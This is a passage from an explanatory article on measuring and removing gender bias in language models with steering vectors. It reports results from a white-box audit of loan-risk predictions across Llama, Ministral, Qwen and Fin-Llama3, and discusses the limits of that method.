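The protected version kept more of the factual effect than ordinary removal (63% against 47%), but also more of the stereotypes (53% against 32%). For this model, the protection seems to have weakened the intervention rather than made it more selective. The result was slightly better for Llama 2 13B, where the protected version kept 64% of the factual effect and 49% of the stereotypes, compared with 49% and 40% for ordinary removal.

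### Steering to measure bias

The overlap matters less if the goal is to detect bias instead of removing it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used gender directions to test whether a model's decisions depend on gender. In one test, language models assessed 1,000 real loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks. The usual way to check for bias is to write "female" or "male" in the profile and compare the results. Cyberey and colleagues instead left the gender unknown and changed it inside the model:

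h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · v] v + λ u

The subtraction first moves every applicant to the same neutral point along v. This point comes from the neutral sentences that helped find the direction, not from the loan profiles, so the formula doesn't include the re-centring that Winogenerated required. The vector u is v scaled so that λ = −1 to λ = 1 covers the normal range from masculine to feminine. The bias score is the slope of the prediction with respect to λ. A negative score means the model is less likely to predict bad credit for women.

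| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Gender changed inside the model | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

Llama seemed almost fair when the profile stated the gender. Steering and adding first names that belong almost exclusively to one gender both indicated a much stronger preference for women. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, stating the gender gave the opposite result from the other two methods. Training may have removed the effect of the word "female" in a loan application but not the effect of a woman's name.

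However, the numbers are not directly comparable. The steering score is the change for one unit of λ, and the full range from masculine to feminine is two units, whereas the other columns compare two groups. The close match for Llama also holds only for the most gendered names. When Cyberey and colleagues included names that were at least 90% one gender, Llama's score dropped to −1.26.

The gender direction may also capture traits other than gender. Cyberey and colleagues derived it from the sentences with stereotyped adjectives, and some of those adjectives came from Gaucher and colleagues' word lists, which class "honest" and "trustworthy" as feminine and "reckless" and "impulsive" as masculine. If the direction contains some of these traits, moving an applicant towards "feminine" could also make the applicant seem more trustworthy, so a lower predicted risk would be unsurprising.

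Cyberey and colleagues found that steering barely changed how much the predictions depended on credit history, savings and other details in the profile, but the profiles don't describe anyone's character. They got better evidence against this explanation by repeating the test with a direction from a different collection of texts, whose writers' gender was on record. That direction gave almost the same score for Llama (−4.82), but much weaker scores for Ministral (−0.93) and Fin-Llama3 (−2.15).
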